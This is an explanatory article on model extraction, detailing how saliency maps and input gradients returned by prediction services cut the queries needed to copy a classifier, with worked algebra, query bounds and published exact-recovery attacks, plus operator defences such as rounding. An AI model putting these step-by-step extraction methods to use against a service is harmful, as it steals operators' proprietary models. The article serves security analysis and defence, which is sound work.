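# How saliency maps lower the query cost of stealing a neural network, and how to limit it

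## What the service returns and what the attacker wants

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine learning model using only its answers to inputs they send. The usual target is a prediction service, where a company keeps the internals of its trained model secret and charges customers to submit inputs. Some of these services also explain their answers, often with a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the result. Explanations help customers check decisions, but they also reveal information about the model that the answers alone do not, so an attacker may need far fewer inputs to build the copy. The operator therefore has to decide how much detail to return, and to whom.

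The secret model is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the surrogate. A query is one input sent to the service, together with everything the service returns for it.

### Labels, scores and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers (the features), and assigns it to one of several classes. The features are pixel brightnesses for a photograph, and might be income, age and existing debt for a loan application. A neural network first computes one raw number per class, called the logit. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to give a score for each class. The label is the name of the class with the highest score. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" give scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat". A service may return the label alone, the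 label with its score, or all the scores.

Two different gradients come up in this subject, and they are easy to confuse. During training, the developer holds the examples fixed, works out how the model's error would change as each internal weight changed, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Those rates make up the gradient with respect to the weights. They arise inside the training process, and a customer has no use for them. For the input gradient the weights stay fixed and the input varies. It is the list of rates at which one output f(x) changes as each feature changes:

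∇ₓf(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

The list has one entry per feature, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an input gradient of 150,528 numbers.

Suppose a classifier gives an image of four grey pixels a "cat" score of 0.700. Brightening the top-left pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 0.706, a rate of 0.6. The same step at the top right lowers the score to 0.698, a rate of −0.2. At the bottom left the score doesn't change, and at the bottom right it rises to 0.701, a rate of 0.1. The input gradient is therefore (0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.1). To turn this into a saliency map, the service drops the signs, scales the largest value to full brightness and paints each value where its pixel was. The top left is then white, the top right a third as bright, the bottom right a sixth as bright and the bottom left black. The map shows a customer which pixels mattered, but an attacker who has only the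 map doesn't get the gradient's signs or overall scale.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, treats the raw input gradient as the most basic saliency map. Most later methods transform it. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average it over several inputs, and Grad-CAM produces a coarser map of regions.

### Three kinds of copy

How much an attacker has to learn depends on what the copy is for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguished three goals, and later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) keeps the distinction.

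The easiest goal is an accurate surrogate. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer, and an attacker who wants to stop paying for predictions or to sell a rival product needs little else. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. It matters to an attacker who wants to test attacks on the surrogate first, for instance by finding inputs that fool it and then trying them on the real service. The two goals conflict wherever the target is wrong. If the target is right on 90 of 100 test images, a surrogate that is right on all 100 has a fidelity of only 90%, because perfect fidelity would require it to repeat the target's ten mistakes.

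Functional equivalence, the hardest goal, means the copy agrees with the original on every possible input, including inputs no camera would produce. Even such a copy may have different weights. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying them.

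Fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs, and the choice of inputs makes a large difference. Jagielski and colleagues tested a very well-informed attacker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The attacker trained a surrogate on the target's answers, using the same random starting weights and order of training examples as the target. Fidelity was 93.7% on ordinary test images, 73.6% on images altered to mislead the target and 65.7% on random noise. An operator therefore needs to know which inputs were used to interpret a reported fidelity. The experiment also suggests that training on the target's answers is a poor way to achieve functional equivalence. The known attacks that achieve it solve for the weights directly.

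### Why attackers count queries

The attacker pays for queries and for the computing power to train the surrogate, but the operator can see and control only the queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how services typically charge per query. A provider can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns and restrict access. The query budget is the number of queries that an attacker can afford or that the operator allows.

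Price alone has not been much of a barrier. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google's minimum charge was $0.50 per 1,000 queries and that Amazon's service had a delay of roughly 100 milliseconds per query. At those rates, a million queries would cost $500 and take about 28 hours if sent one after another. Limits on query volume and the risk of getting caught are probably bigger barriers. Cutting an attack from a million queries to ten thousand may save little money but still make conspicuous traffic look ordinary.

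The number of queries also depends on the attacker's skill, even when the service returns no explanations. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues compared ordinary training on the target's answers with a method that also learns from images the attacker never sent to the target. The second method reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 86.5% with 4,000. Any reduction attributed to saliency maps has to be compared with this sixteenfold reduction, which came from better technique alone.

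A query here means one request from outside, no matter how many times the server runs the target model to answer it. Some explanation methods run the model many times for a single request.

### Stealing models in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues showed how much scores alone could reveal. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a weighted sum of the features and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

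p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker knows x and receives p. Inverting the sigmoid gives log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in which only the d weights w and the constant β are unknown. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker has as many equations as unknowns and can solve for the model exactly. On the two-class data sets tested, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the target model was trained on.

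They then attacked live services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. On Amazon, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, and the copy matched the target on every input they tested. On BigML, a smaller provider, they copied two decision trees, using 1,150 queries for one and 4,013 for the other.

Neural networks do not yield equations that can be solved directly, so the attackers trained a surrogate to reproduce the scores. Their target had one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters, which is very small by present standards. The surrogate agreed with it on 98.2% of test inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125. When the service returned only labels, without scores, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries. A gradient gives an attacker more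 information than scores do, so researchers soon began to ask whether explanations make a model easier to steal.

### The attacker assumed here

In most of the research on saliency maps, the attacker has the same access as a customer. They cannot see the weights, but they can send any input and receive a score and an explanation for it. A prediction query returns only a label or scores, while a gradient query also returns the input gradient. Studies differ in whether the attacker knows the target's architecture or has to guess it, and in whether the attacker has relevant real images or no data at all. These differences matter when comparing the studies' numbers.

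Researchers often call this setting "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot look inside the model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (security researchers' abbreviation for a systematisation of knowledge), object that the word covers too much. Authors have applied it to a service that returns a bare label and to one that returns the full input gradient. "White-box" is no better, since it implies that the attacker has the weights. Their remedy is to separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses, and to state six things for every attack:

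- the goal
- the knowledge of the model
- the form of the prediction
- the way in which the attacker gets an explanation
- the data to hand
- the query budget, and whether later queries depend on earlier answers

The objection is sound, and it matters to operators in practice. A model that is secure against black-box extraction when its interface returns only labels could become vulnerable once someone turns on explanations.

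The fourth item needs the most care. Oksuz and colleagues found five ways in the literature for attackers to get an explanation. In the one considered here, the service itself returns the explanation to the caller. In the others, attackers compute one from predictions, obtain a report made for somebody else, have inside access to the model, or study an explanatory model that the owner has published. Controlling the explanations the service returns does little about those four.

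The evidence concerns classifiers and models that return scores. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of explanation-based attacks. Thirteen of these deal with extraction, and the models they target work on images, tables of data or graphs. Applying the query counts to systems that generate text would be guesswork.

### What commercial services return

Milli and colleagues described the service they attacked as a "hypothetical explanation API". Commercial explanation services exist, but Google and Amazon document outputs that differ from the raw gradient. Many of these outputs are based on Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide credit for a result among the players, in this case the features. SHAP is a family of methods for computing Shapley values.

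| Service | Type of model | Method | Form of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Any, including ensembles of trees | Sampled Shapley | A number per feature |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Neural networks on tables or images | Integrated Gradients | A number per feature, or an image overlay |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Image classifiers | XRAI | An overlay of influential regions |
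| Google BigQuery ML | Linear and logistic regression | Shapley values | Weight times standardised feature value |
| Google BigQuery ML | Boosted trees, random forests | Tree SHAP or a faster approximation | A number per feature |
| Google BigQuery ML | Neural networks | Integrated Gradients | A number per feature |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Models on tables or text | Kernel SHAP | A number per feature (or piece of text) and class |

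Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that returns the predicted class with an overlay marking the most influential pixels. By default, the overlay for Integrated Gradients outlines regions and highlights only positive contributions, though Google Cloud also offers a per-pixel display. Such an overlay contains much less information than a list of signed numbers. AWS's *Invoke the endpoint* describes a format closer to what an attacker would like, a structured text file (JSON) with the predictions and, for each record, the attributions for every feature.

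Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* gives the attribution in a linear model as the weight multiplied by the standardised feature value. For numerical features, this is a straight line in the feature, so two points determine it. If the service returns the numbers without coarse rounding, two explained rows that differ in every feature would reveal all the slopes, and the prediction would supply the constant. The equations of 2016 needed d + 1 queries to do the same.

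The caller can also change some settings. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for the explain call, the caller can substitute a different baseline and raise the number of steps, but cannot change the method. If the baseline were very close to the input, the average would be close to the gradient at the input. This follows from the definition of Integrated Gradients, but how well it would work depends on the precision of the returned numbers.

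Neither detail means that strangers can read these explanations today. In AWS's description of online explanations, an application calls the service and receives the predictions and attributions together. Outside customers see only what that application passes on, and the operator has to decide what that should include.

Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026 and plans to shut it down on March 16, 2027. The deprecation notice does not mention BigQuery ML. It refers customers to open-source libraries for SHAP and for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Operators who switch to these libraries will run the explainer themselves and have to set their own rules for what the server returns.

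## Estimating what one gradient gives away

An operator who has to set those rules can make a first estimate of the attacker's query count without running an attack. The estimate requires the number of input features, the number of classes, the rough size of the model and a list of what the server returns for each query. It is exact for linear and logistic models, but for neural networks it is only a lower limit, sometimes far below the true number.

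### Linear and logistic models

A linear model computes f(x) = w·x + β, so its input gradient is the weight vector w at every x. One gradient query therefore returns all the weights, and the attacker gets β by subtracting w·x from the output.

Logistic regression needs one more step, because its score p is the sigmoid of the weighted sum. The slope of the sigmoid at that point is p(1 − p), which gives

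∇ₓp = p(1 − p) · w

Suppose a model has three features, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant. At the input (1, 1, 0), the weighted sum is 1 and the score is 0.731. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197, so the service returns a gradient of about (0.393, −0.197, 0.098). The attacker also has the score, so can compute this factor, divide the gradient by it and recover (2, −1, 0.5), apart from rounding. Since log(p / (1 − p)) and w·x both equal 1, the constant β must be zero, and the attacker has a functionally equivalent copy of the target after one query.

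Milli and colleagues compare this single query with 784 prediction queries for a logistic model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Their count leaves out the constant, which would make it 785. Their formula also covers only a single sigmoid, but the model they tested sorts digits into ten classes, so whether one query is enough depends on which gradients the service returns.

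### Ten classes

A ten-class linear model has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class, and softmax turns the ten logits into scores p₁ to p₁₀. The gradient of one class's score is

∇ₓp_k = p_k (w_k − w̄), where w̄ = p₁w₁ + … + p₁₀w₁₀

Dividing each gradient by its score leaves w_k − w̄. Subtracting one class's result from another's cancels the average w̄ and leaves w_k − w_j, the difference between two weight vectors. The attacker can't get the individual vectors this way, but doesn't need them. Adding the same vector to all ten would raise every logit equally and leave the scores unchanged. For the constants, the attacker can use a relation from Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*:

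ln(p_k / p_j) = (w_k − w_j)·x + (b_k − b_j)

Everything here is known except the last bracket, so if the service returns the gradients of all ten scores, one query still gives a functionally equivalent copy.

A service that explains only the winning class returns much less. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image the scores 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "fox". Dividing the cat gradient by the cat score gives

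0.33 w_cat − 0.24 w_dog − 0.09 w_fox

This is one mixture of three weight vectors, and the attacker cannot tell how much of it comes from "dog" and how much from "fox". A second input with different scores gives a different mixture of the same vectors, and the attacker can then solve the two equations for both differences. Similarly, a model with ten classes requires nine suitable queries. This assumes that the service returns all the scores. If it returns only the highest score, the attacker doesn't know the proportions of the mixture and the equations are no longer linear.

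How much a gradient reveals also depends on which output the explainer differentiates. If it differentiates the winning logit instead of the score, the gradient is that class's weight vector, and the attacker can collect all ten vectors from ten inputs, each with a different winning class.

### The price of a gradient without an explanation

An attacker who receives only scores can still measure a gradient. They query an input x, then raise one feature at a time by a small step s and query again:

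∂f/∂x_j ≈ (f(x + s·e_j) − f(x)) / s

Here e_j is the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This is the method of finite differences, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses it to recover a linear model's weights one feature at a time. Estimating a gradient over d features takes d + 1 score queries, one for the starting point and one for each feature. That is 21 queries for a loan model with 20 features, 785 for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

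An attacker could run any gradient attack against a service that returns only scores, by using d + 1 queries to estimate each gradient. Explanations therefore can't reduce the query count of the best possible attack by more than a factor of d + 1, as long as the scores are precise enough for the subtraction to work. Milli and colleagues make this substitution in their own algorithm for two-layer networks, and its query count grows by a factor of d.

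The cap often overstates the saving, because a score query usually returns every class's score at once. The 785 queries that measure one class's gradient on an MNIST digit also measure the gradients of all ten classes, and for a linear model they recover the whole model. For a service that explains only the winning class, the fair comparison is therefore 785 score queries against nine explained ones, a saving of about 87 times.

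Finite differences require scores, because a small change to the input almost never changes the label. For a service that has returned only labels, adding gradients is therefore a bigger change than the number of queries each gradient replaces would suggest.

### A minimum number of queries

For larger models, an assessor can count unknowns. Each number the service returns gives the attacker one equation. If the model has P unknown parameters and each query returns R independent numbers, exact recovery takes at least P / R queries.

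P should leave out parameters that have no effect on the answers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) explains that the doubling and halving of a ReLU unit's weights described earlier works with any positive factor, so P falls by one for each hidden unit. R should leave out numbers that the attacker could work out from the others. For example, when ten scores add up to 1, only nine of the scores and nine of their gradients are independent.

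Take a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units, one output and no constants. It has 78,500 weights, or 78,400 after removing one per hidden unit. If the service returns only the output, each query gives the attacker one number, so the attack needs at least 78,400 queries. If the service also returns the gradient, each query gives 785 numbers and the minimum falls to 100, one per hidden unit. With d inputs and h hidden units, the minimum is on the order of dh prediction queries or h gradient queries. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on such networks uses only predictions and needs on the order of dh queries, so the bound for prediction queries is close to what an attacker can achieve.

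The table applies the count to two models. The first is a ten-class linear model on MNIST, which has 7,065 unknowns that affect the answers. The second is the small neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied in 2016, which has 105 input features, five classes and about 2,200 such unknowns.

| Returned with each query | Minimum queries, linear model | Minimum queries, 2016 network |
|---|---|---|
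| All scores | 785 | about 550 |
| All scores and the gradient of the winning class | 9 | 21 |
| All scores and all their gradients | 1 | 6 |

The algebra above reaches all three minimums for the linear model. The 2016 network is harder, because there may be no attack that reaches its minimums. Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 score queries to make their closest copy, about twenty times the minimum.

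The counting bound can also be too high, because it applies only to exact recovery and an attacker may need only a close copy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns using 41,216 equations, a tenth of the number needed to determine the weights. The surrogate's class probabilities still differed from the target's by only about one part in a thousand. The bound is therefore not a safe query limit for an operator who wants to prevent close copies.

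### Repeated gradients in ReLU networks

For a deep network, the bound can be unrealistically low. A score and its gradient contain 150,529 numbers, so the bound for a network with ten million parameters is 67 queries, too few to expect an attack to succeed. The calculation assumes that every query supplies new equations, but in a ReLU network many of the equations repeat.

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. While no unit switches between these states, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into linear regions, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes their boundaries as the inputs at which some unit switches.

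A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the effect:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (2, 1) both units are active, the output is 7 and the gradient is (1, 5). From these three numbers, the attacker can work out that the function is x₁ + 5x₂ throughout the region. A second query at (2.1, 1.3) returns 8.6 and the same gradient, both of which the attacker could have calculated. At (1, 2) the second unit is inactive and the gradient is (3, 3). Activating that unit changes the gradient by (−2, 2), which is its incoming weights (1, −1) multiplied by its outgoing weight of −2. Comparing gradients across a boundary therefore isolates one hidden unit, and the exact attack on two-layer networks relies on this.

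The repetition is harder to see when a service returns softmax scores, because the scores vary within a region and this makes their gradients vary too. Once the attacker converts these gradients into differences between weight vectors, as in the ten-class case, the results are identical across the region. The returned gradients can therefore differ even when a query adds no new information. Counting the distinct regions that the queries reach would give a better estimate, but neither the attacker nor the service can easily predict that number. Cong and colleagues note that region sizes vary greatly between models, and that an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary.

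Extra outputs can also be redundant. When a single unit switches, the gradients of all the outputs change by multiples of the same vector. In a network with 784 inputs and ten outputs, these changes contain 7,840 numbers, but only 793 are independent. The bound for "all scores and all their gradients" can therefore be too low even when every query reaches a new region.

Regions also increase the number of queries needed to measure a gradient from scores. If a step crosses a boundary, the finite difference mixes two linear functions and gives the gradient of neither. Cong and colleagues' method detects this by sampling d + 1 points in a small cube around the input and checking whether one linear function fits them all, along with the original input. If none does, it halves the cube's edge and tries again. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method always finished in fewer than 20 rounds. Each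 round uses 785 new points, so one reliable gradient could still take nearly 15,000 score queries. An attacker doesn't need these queries if the service returns the gradient.

### Confident scores and limited precision

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the score is one half, and it shrinks quickly as the model becomes certain. When the input of the three-weight model changes from (1, 1, 0) to (10, 10, 0), the score rises to 0.99995 and the gradient falls to about (0.00009, −0.00005, 0.00002). If the service reports four decimal places, the attacker sees a score of 1.0000 and a gradient of (0.0001, 0, 0). The attacker then can't divide by p(1 − p), which comes out as zero, and has lost the information about two of the three weights. The attack still works with unrounded numbers, and an attacker who can choose inputs freely will look for ones the model is uncertain about. The estimate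 is most likely to overstate the risk when the attacker has only ordinary images that the model classifies with near certainty.

Rounding harms finite differences more than gradients. Suppose the service rounds the score to four decimals and the attacker, starting again from (1, 1, 0), takes steps of 0.0001. The rounded score changes only for the second feature, from 0.7311 to 0.7310, so the attacker calculates weights of (0, −5.1, 0). A gradient rounded to four decimals still gives (2.00, −1.00, 0.50). Longer steps would solve the problem in a logistic model, where the attacker can convert scores to log(p / (1 − p)) and take steps of any length. In a ReLU network, a longer step is more likely to leave the region. An operator who rounds scores but returns precise gradients may therefore make the explanation worth more than d + 1 queries.

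Precision matters even without deliberate rounding because computers store numbers in 64, 32 or 16 bits. Abad and colleagues tested the recovery of hidden units' weights in all three formats and found that finite precision was a significant source of error. They reduced this error, most clearly at 32 bits, by combining the gradient changes of all the outputs instead of using just one output's. The counting bound should leave out these repeated numbers, but they still help an attacker because each has a different rounding error. The method needs no extra queries when the service already returns every output.

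## Recovering a two-layer network exactly

The counting bound for a network with 100 hidden units is 100 gradient queries, but it doesn't show how to recover the network. In 2018, Milli and colleagues gave an algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and proved that it usually returns a functionally equivalent copy. Their result covers only a simplified network, and the proof contains a small error that slightly changes the query count. The algorithm still matters to operators because later attacks use its main idea without needing gradients.

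### Where the gradient jumps

The target computes

f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(A_h·x, 0)

Here A_i is the list of incoming weights of hidden unit i, and w_i is its single outgoing weight. The network has no bias terms, and the service returns f(x) itself, without a softmax. Milli and colleagues assume that every A_i has length 1 and that no two are nearly parallel, meaning that the dot product of any two is at least some number c away from both 1 and −1. They also assume that the A_i are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This last assumption is the most restrictive, because it rules out any network with more hidden units than inputs.

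The gradient jumps only where a unit switches on or off, as in the earlier two-unit example. An active unit i adds w_iA_i to the gradient and an inactive one adds nothing, so the jump is w_iA_i when unit i switches on and −w_iA_i when it switches off.

The attacker picks two random vectors u and v and moves along the line u + tv. Each A_i·x changes at a constant rate along the line, so it passes through zero exactly once, and a long enough segment crosses the boundaries of all h units. The attacker finds the crossings by binary search. At each step, they compare the gradients at the left end and the middle of the interval, and keep the left half if the gradients differ or the right half if they don't. When the interval is no longer than a chosen resolution ε, they record the difference between the gradients at its ends and start the next search from its right end.

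### An example by hand

Take f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) − 3·max(x₂, 0) and the line (−1, −3) + t(1, 1), on which x₁ = t − 1 and x₂ = t − 3.

| Part of the line | Active units | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| t < 1 | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 < t < 3 | first | 2t − 2 | (2, 0) |
| t > 3 | both | 7 − t | (2, −3) |

The gradient jumps by (2, 0) at t = 1 and by (0, −3) at t = 3. Suppose the attacker searches from t = −5 to t = 5 with a resolution of 0.5. The gradients at −5 and 0 are equal, so the attacker keeps the right half. Querying the midpoints 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.9375 then narrows the interval to 0.9375–1.25, and the gradient difference across it is (2, 0). The second search starts at 1.25, and three more midpoints isolate the second jump, (0, −3). The two searches take ten gradient queries in total.

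The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its boundary each unit is active. The jump (0, −3) fits −3·max(x₂, 0) switching on, but it also fits −3·max(−x₂, 0) switching off. To settle this, the algorithm includes both sides of each boundary with unknown coefficients:

f(x) = a₁·max(2x₁, 0) + b₁·max(−2x₁, 0) + a₂·max(3x₂, 0) + b₂·max(−3x₂, 0)

With h hidden units there are 2h unknowns, so the attacker needs 2h function values. They choose h points in one linear region, along with the mirror image −x of each point x. In a network without bias terms, going from x to −x turns every active unit off and every inactive unit on, so the equations separate into two groups of h.

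At (1, 1) the target returns −1, so 2a₁ + 3a₂ = −1. At (2, 1) it returns 1, so 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 1. Solving these equations gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. The target returns 0 at both (−1, −1) and (−2, −1), so b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The copy is max(2x₁, 0) − max(3x₂, 0), the same function as the target.

### The theorem and its constants

Milli and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers f exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, using O(h log(h/δ)) queries. The attacker chooses the failure probability δ, and O means "at most a fixed multiple of". The algorithm reports when it fails. The bound on queries does not depend on the number of inputs d, because a larger input makes each gradient longer but adds no boundaries to find.

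The proof also supplies the constants. If the search runs from t = −l to t = l, it can fail because a crossing lies outside that range or because two crossings lie within ε of each other. The proof's lemmas put the chance of the first at no more than 2/(πl) for each unit, and the chance of the second at no more than 3^(4/3)·(ε/c)^(2/3) for each pair. Adding these up with l = h² and setting the total equal to δ gives

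ε = (c/9) · (δ − 2/(πh))^(3/2) / h³

The paper has δ + 2π/h inside the bracket, which does not follow from its lemmas. The mistake has little effect on the count and none on the growth rate. In the case below, the printed formula makes the resolution 2.3 times too coarse, so the lemmas guarantee a failure rate of at most 17% instead of 10%. Correcting the formula adds one halving per unit.

With 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, δ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the resolution is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the search range runs from −10,000 to 10,000, so each search takes up to 44 halvings. Each halving needs one new gradient, so the searches take about 4,400 gradient queries. Finding the signs takes another 200 function values.

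This is probably pessimistic. If the A_i are at right angles to one another, the positions of the jumps are statistically independent, and a resolution of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ gives the same failure rate. The attacker then needs about 2,900 gradient queries.

If a service returns only scores, the attacker can estimate each gradient by finite differences, which raises the count to O(dh log(h/δ)), or about 3.5 million queries here. Most of these queries are unnecessary. At a midpoint, the attacker only needs to know whether the slope along the line has changed, which takes two scores. They need a full gradient only once in each of the 101 stretches between jumps, so the total falls to about 88,000. Jagielski and colleagues remove the logarithm in the same way.

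| Network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units | Queries |
|---|---|
| Counting bound with gradients | 100 |
| Algorithm of Milli and colleagues | about 4,400, plus 200 for the signs |
| Counting bound with scores only | 78,400 |
| Scores only, one full gradient per stretch | about 88,000 |
| Scores only, a full gradient at every step | about 3.5 million |

For this network, gradients reduce the number of queries the best exact attack needs by a factor of between 17 and 785. The lower figure is the ratio of the score-only counting bound to the number of queries used by the algorithm of Milli and colleagues, and the upper figure is the cap of d + 1.

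The score-only theorem is also hard to apply in practice because its proof requires a finite-difference step of at most δε / (2(2 − δ)lh). (The theorem as printed has ε in place of h.) With these numbers the step is less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to change an input just above 1, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. A working attack has to take larger steps and tolerate some errors.

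### Where the algorithm breaks

Two jumps can fall inside one interval. If the line in the example starts at (−1, −1.2), the jumps are at t = 1 and t = 1.2. The search again stops at the interval 0.9375–1.25, but the difference is now (2, −3), which belongs to neither unit. The second search finds no change and the algorithm reports failure, so the attacker can try another line or a finer resolution. The algorithm can report this failure only if the attacker knows h. An attacker who doesn't know h has to test the finished copy on new inputs.

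The theorem also assumes that the service accepts any numbers as input. Near the ends of the line in the 100-unit case, the features are in the thousands or tens of thousands, and many are negative. A service that accepts only images with whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255 excludes almost all of that line and prevents queries at two points a billionth apart. The attacker could search within the permitted range and ignore boundaries outside it, because the units with those boundaries stay either on or off for every valid image. But the whole-number steps would merge many jumps, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that setting.

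Returning answers in 32-bit precision hurts the score-only version much more than the gradient version. Within a linear region, gradient queries return identical numbers if the server always adds in the same order, so subtraction still isolates the jump to several digits. With scores near 1 and a finite-difference step of 10⁻⁴, the error in a slope can reach about 0.001, while a typical entry in a unit-length vector of 784 weights is about 0.036. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the logits as 64-bit numbers.

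Rounding the gradients to two decimals has a larger effect. A jump entry is the difference between two rounded numbers, so it can be wrong by up to 0.01, and units with small outgoing weights may show no jump. An attacker can find the same unit on several lines and average its jumps, but the copy is still not exact and the attack takes more queries.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the input, defeats the search. If the server draws new random shifts each time, two queries at the same point return different gradients, so the comparison always finds a change. If it reuses the same shifts, the single jump becomes several smaller ones. For example, with ten shifted copies near t = 1 and six of them past the boundary, the service would return (1.2, 0) instead of (0, 0) or (2, 0). SmoothGrad doesn't protect against copying in general, because Milli and colleagues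 found that it made almost no difference to an attacker who trained a surrogate on the gradients.

Dependent rows look like a more serious obstacle than they are. With three hidden units and two inputs, points in a single linear region give at most two independent equations for three unknowns, so the sign step fails. The attacker can avoid that step by using the identity max(z, 0) = (z + |z|)/2. For the example, this gives

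f(x) = ½·|2x₁| − ½·|3x₂| + L·x

The absolute values are the same whichever sign each jump has. Each one is added if the slope along the line rises at its jump and subtracted if the slope falls. Here the slope rises from 0 to 2 at t = 1 and falls from 2 to −1 at t = 3. The only remaining unknown is L, the combined linear part. Beyond t = 3 the gradient is (2, −3) and the absolute values contribute (1, −1.5), so subtracting gives L = (1, −1.5). The attacker needs no extra queries, and having more hidden units than inputs does not prevent exact recovery.

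Constants inside the units (biases) cause a similar difficulty, because going from x to −x no longer switches every unit. The same identity still works if the attacker knows the exact position of each crossing, and the attacker can then find the remaining constant from one function value. Jagielski and colleagues describe how to find a crossing with five score queries by extending the straight pieces of f from both ends of an interval until they meet. Between t = 0 and t = 2 in the example, the pieces f = 0 and f = 2t − 2 meet at t = 1, and a query there confirms that f is 0. Between t = 0 and t = 4, the pieces f = 0 and f = 7 − t meet at t = 7, outside the interval, so the interval must contain more than one jump.

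More layers are a barrier because a jump in the gradient may come from a unit in any layer, and the boundary of a deeper unit bends. For example, max(max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − 1, 0) switches on where x₁ + x₂ = 1 if both inputs are positive, with a jump of (1, 1). If x₂ is negative, it switches on where x₁ = 1, with a jump of (1, 0). Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to a third layer.

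### Exact copies from scores alone

According to Jagielski and colleagues, Milli and colleagues never implemented the exact algorithm. Jagielski and colleagues built a version that uses only scores and handles biases, and they ran it on real models. It needs no images, since it searches along random lines. On MNIST networks with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, it took 150,000 to 1.2 million queries, or about 12 per parameter. The copies agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images for the smaller networks, and on all but two for the largest.

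Numerical errors limited the method. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which corrupted the bias computed from it and every output that used that bias. In the worst case, a network with 128 hidden units, fidelity fell to 80%. Fidelity rose to 99.75% when the attacker kept the recovered first layer, added a trainable correction to its biases and trained the rest of the network on the target's answers.

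Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended exact recovery to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, again from scores alone. Their attack collects many jumps and computes the weights each one would imply if it came from a first-layer unit. Jumps from the same first-layer unit yield consistent weights wherever the attacker finds them, while jumps from deeper units yield inconsistent ones because those units' boundaries bend. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way. On average, half the units feeding a deeper layer are inactive at any point, so each jump reveals only part of a unit's weights, and the attack combines partial results from several jumps.

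Small errors grow quickly with depth. An error of one part in a million in the first layer becomes about one in 10,000 in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. The attack therefore refines each layer before recovering the next, by recomputing where its units should switch and correcting those positions with new queries.

| Inputs, hidden layers, output | Weights | Score queries | Largest output error |
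|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

On the 128-unit network, the earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used only 1.2 million queries, but its largest output error was about 34. A copy can therefore agree with the target on nearly all test images and still be far from functionally equivalent.

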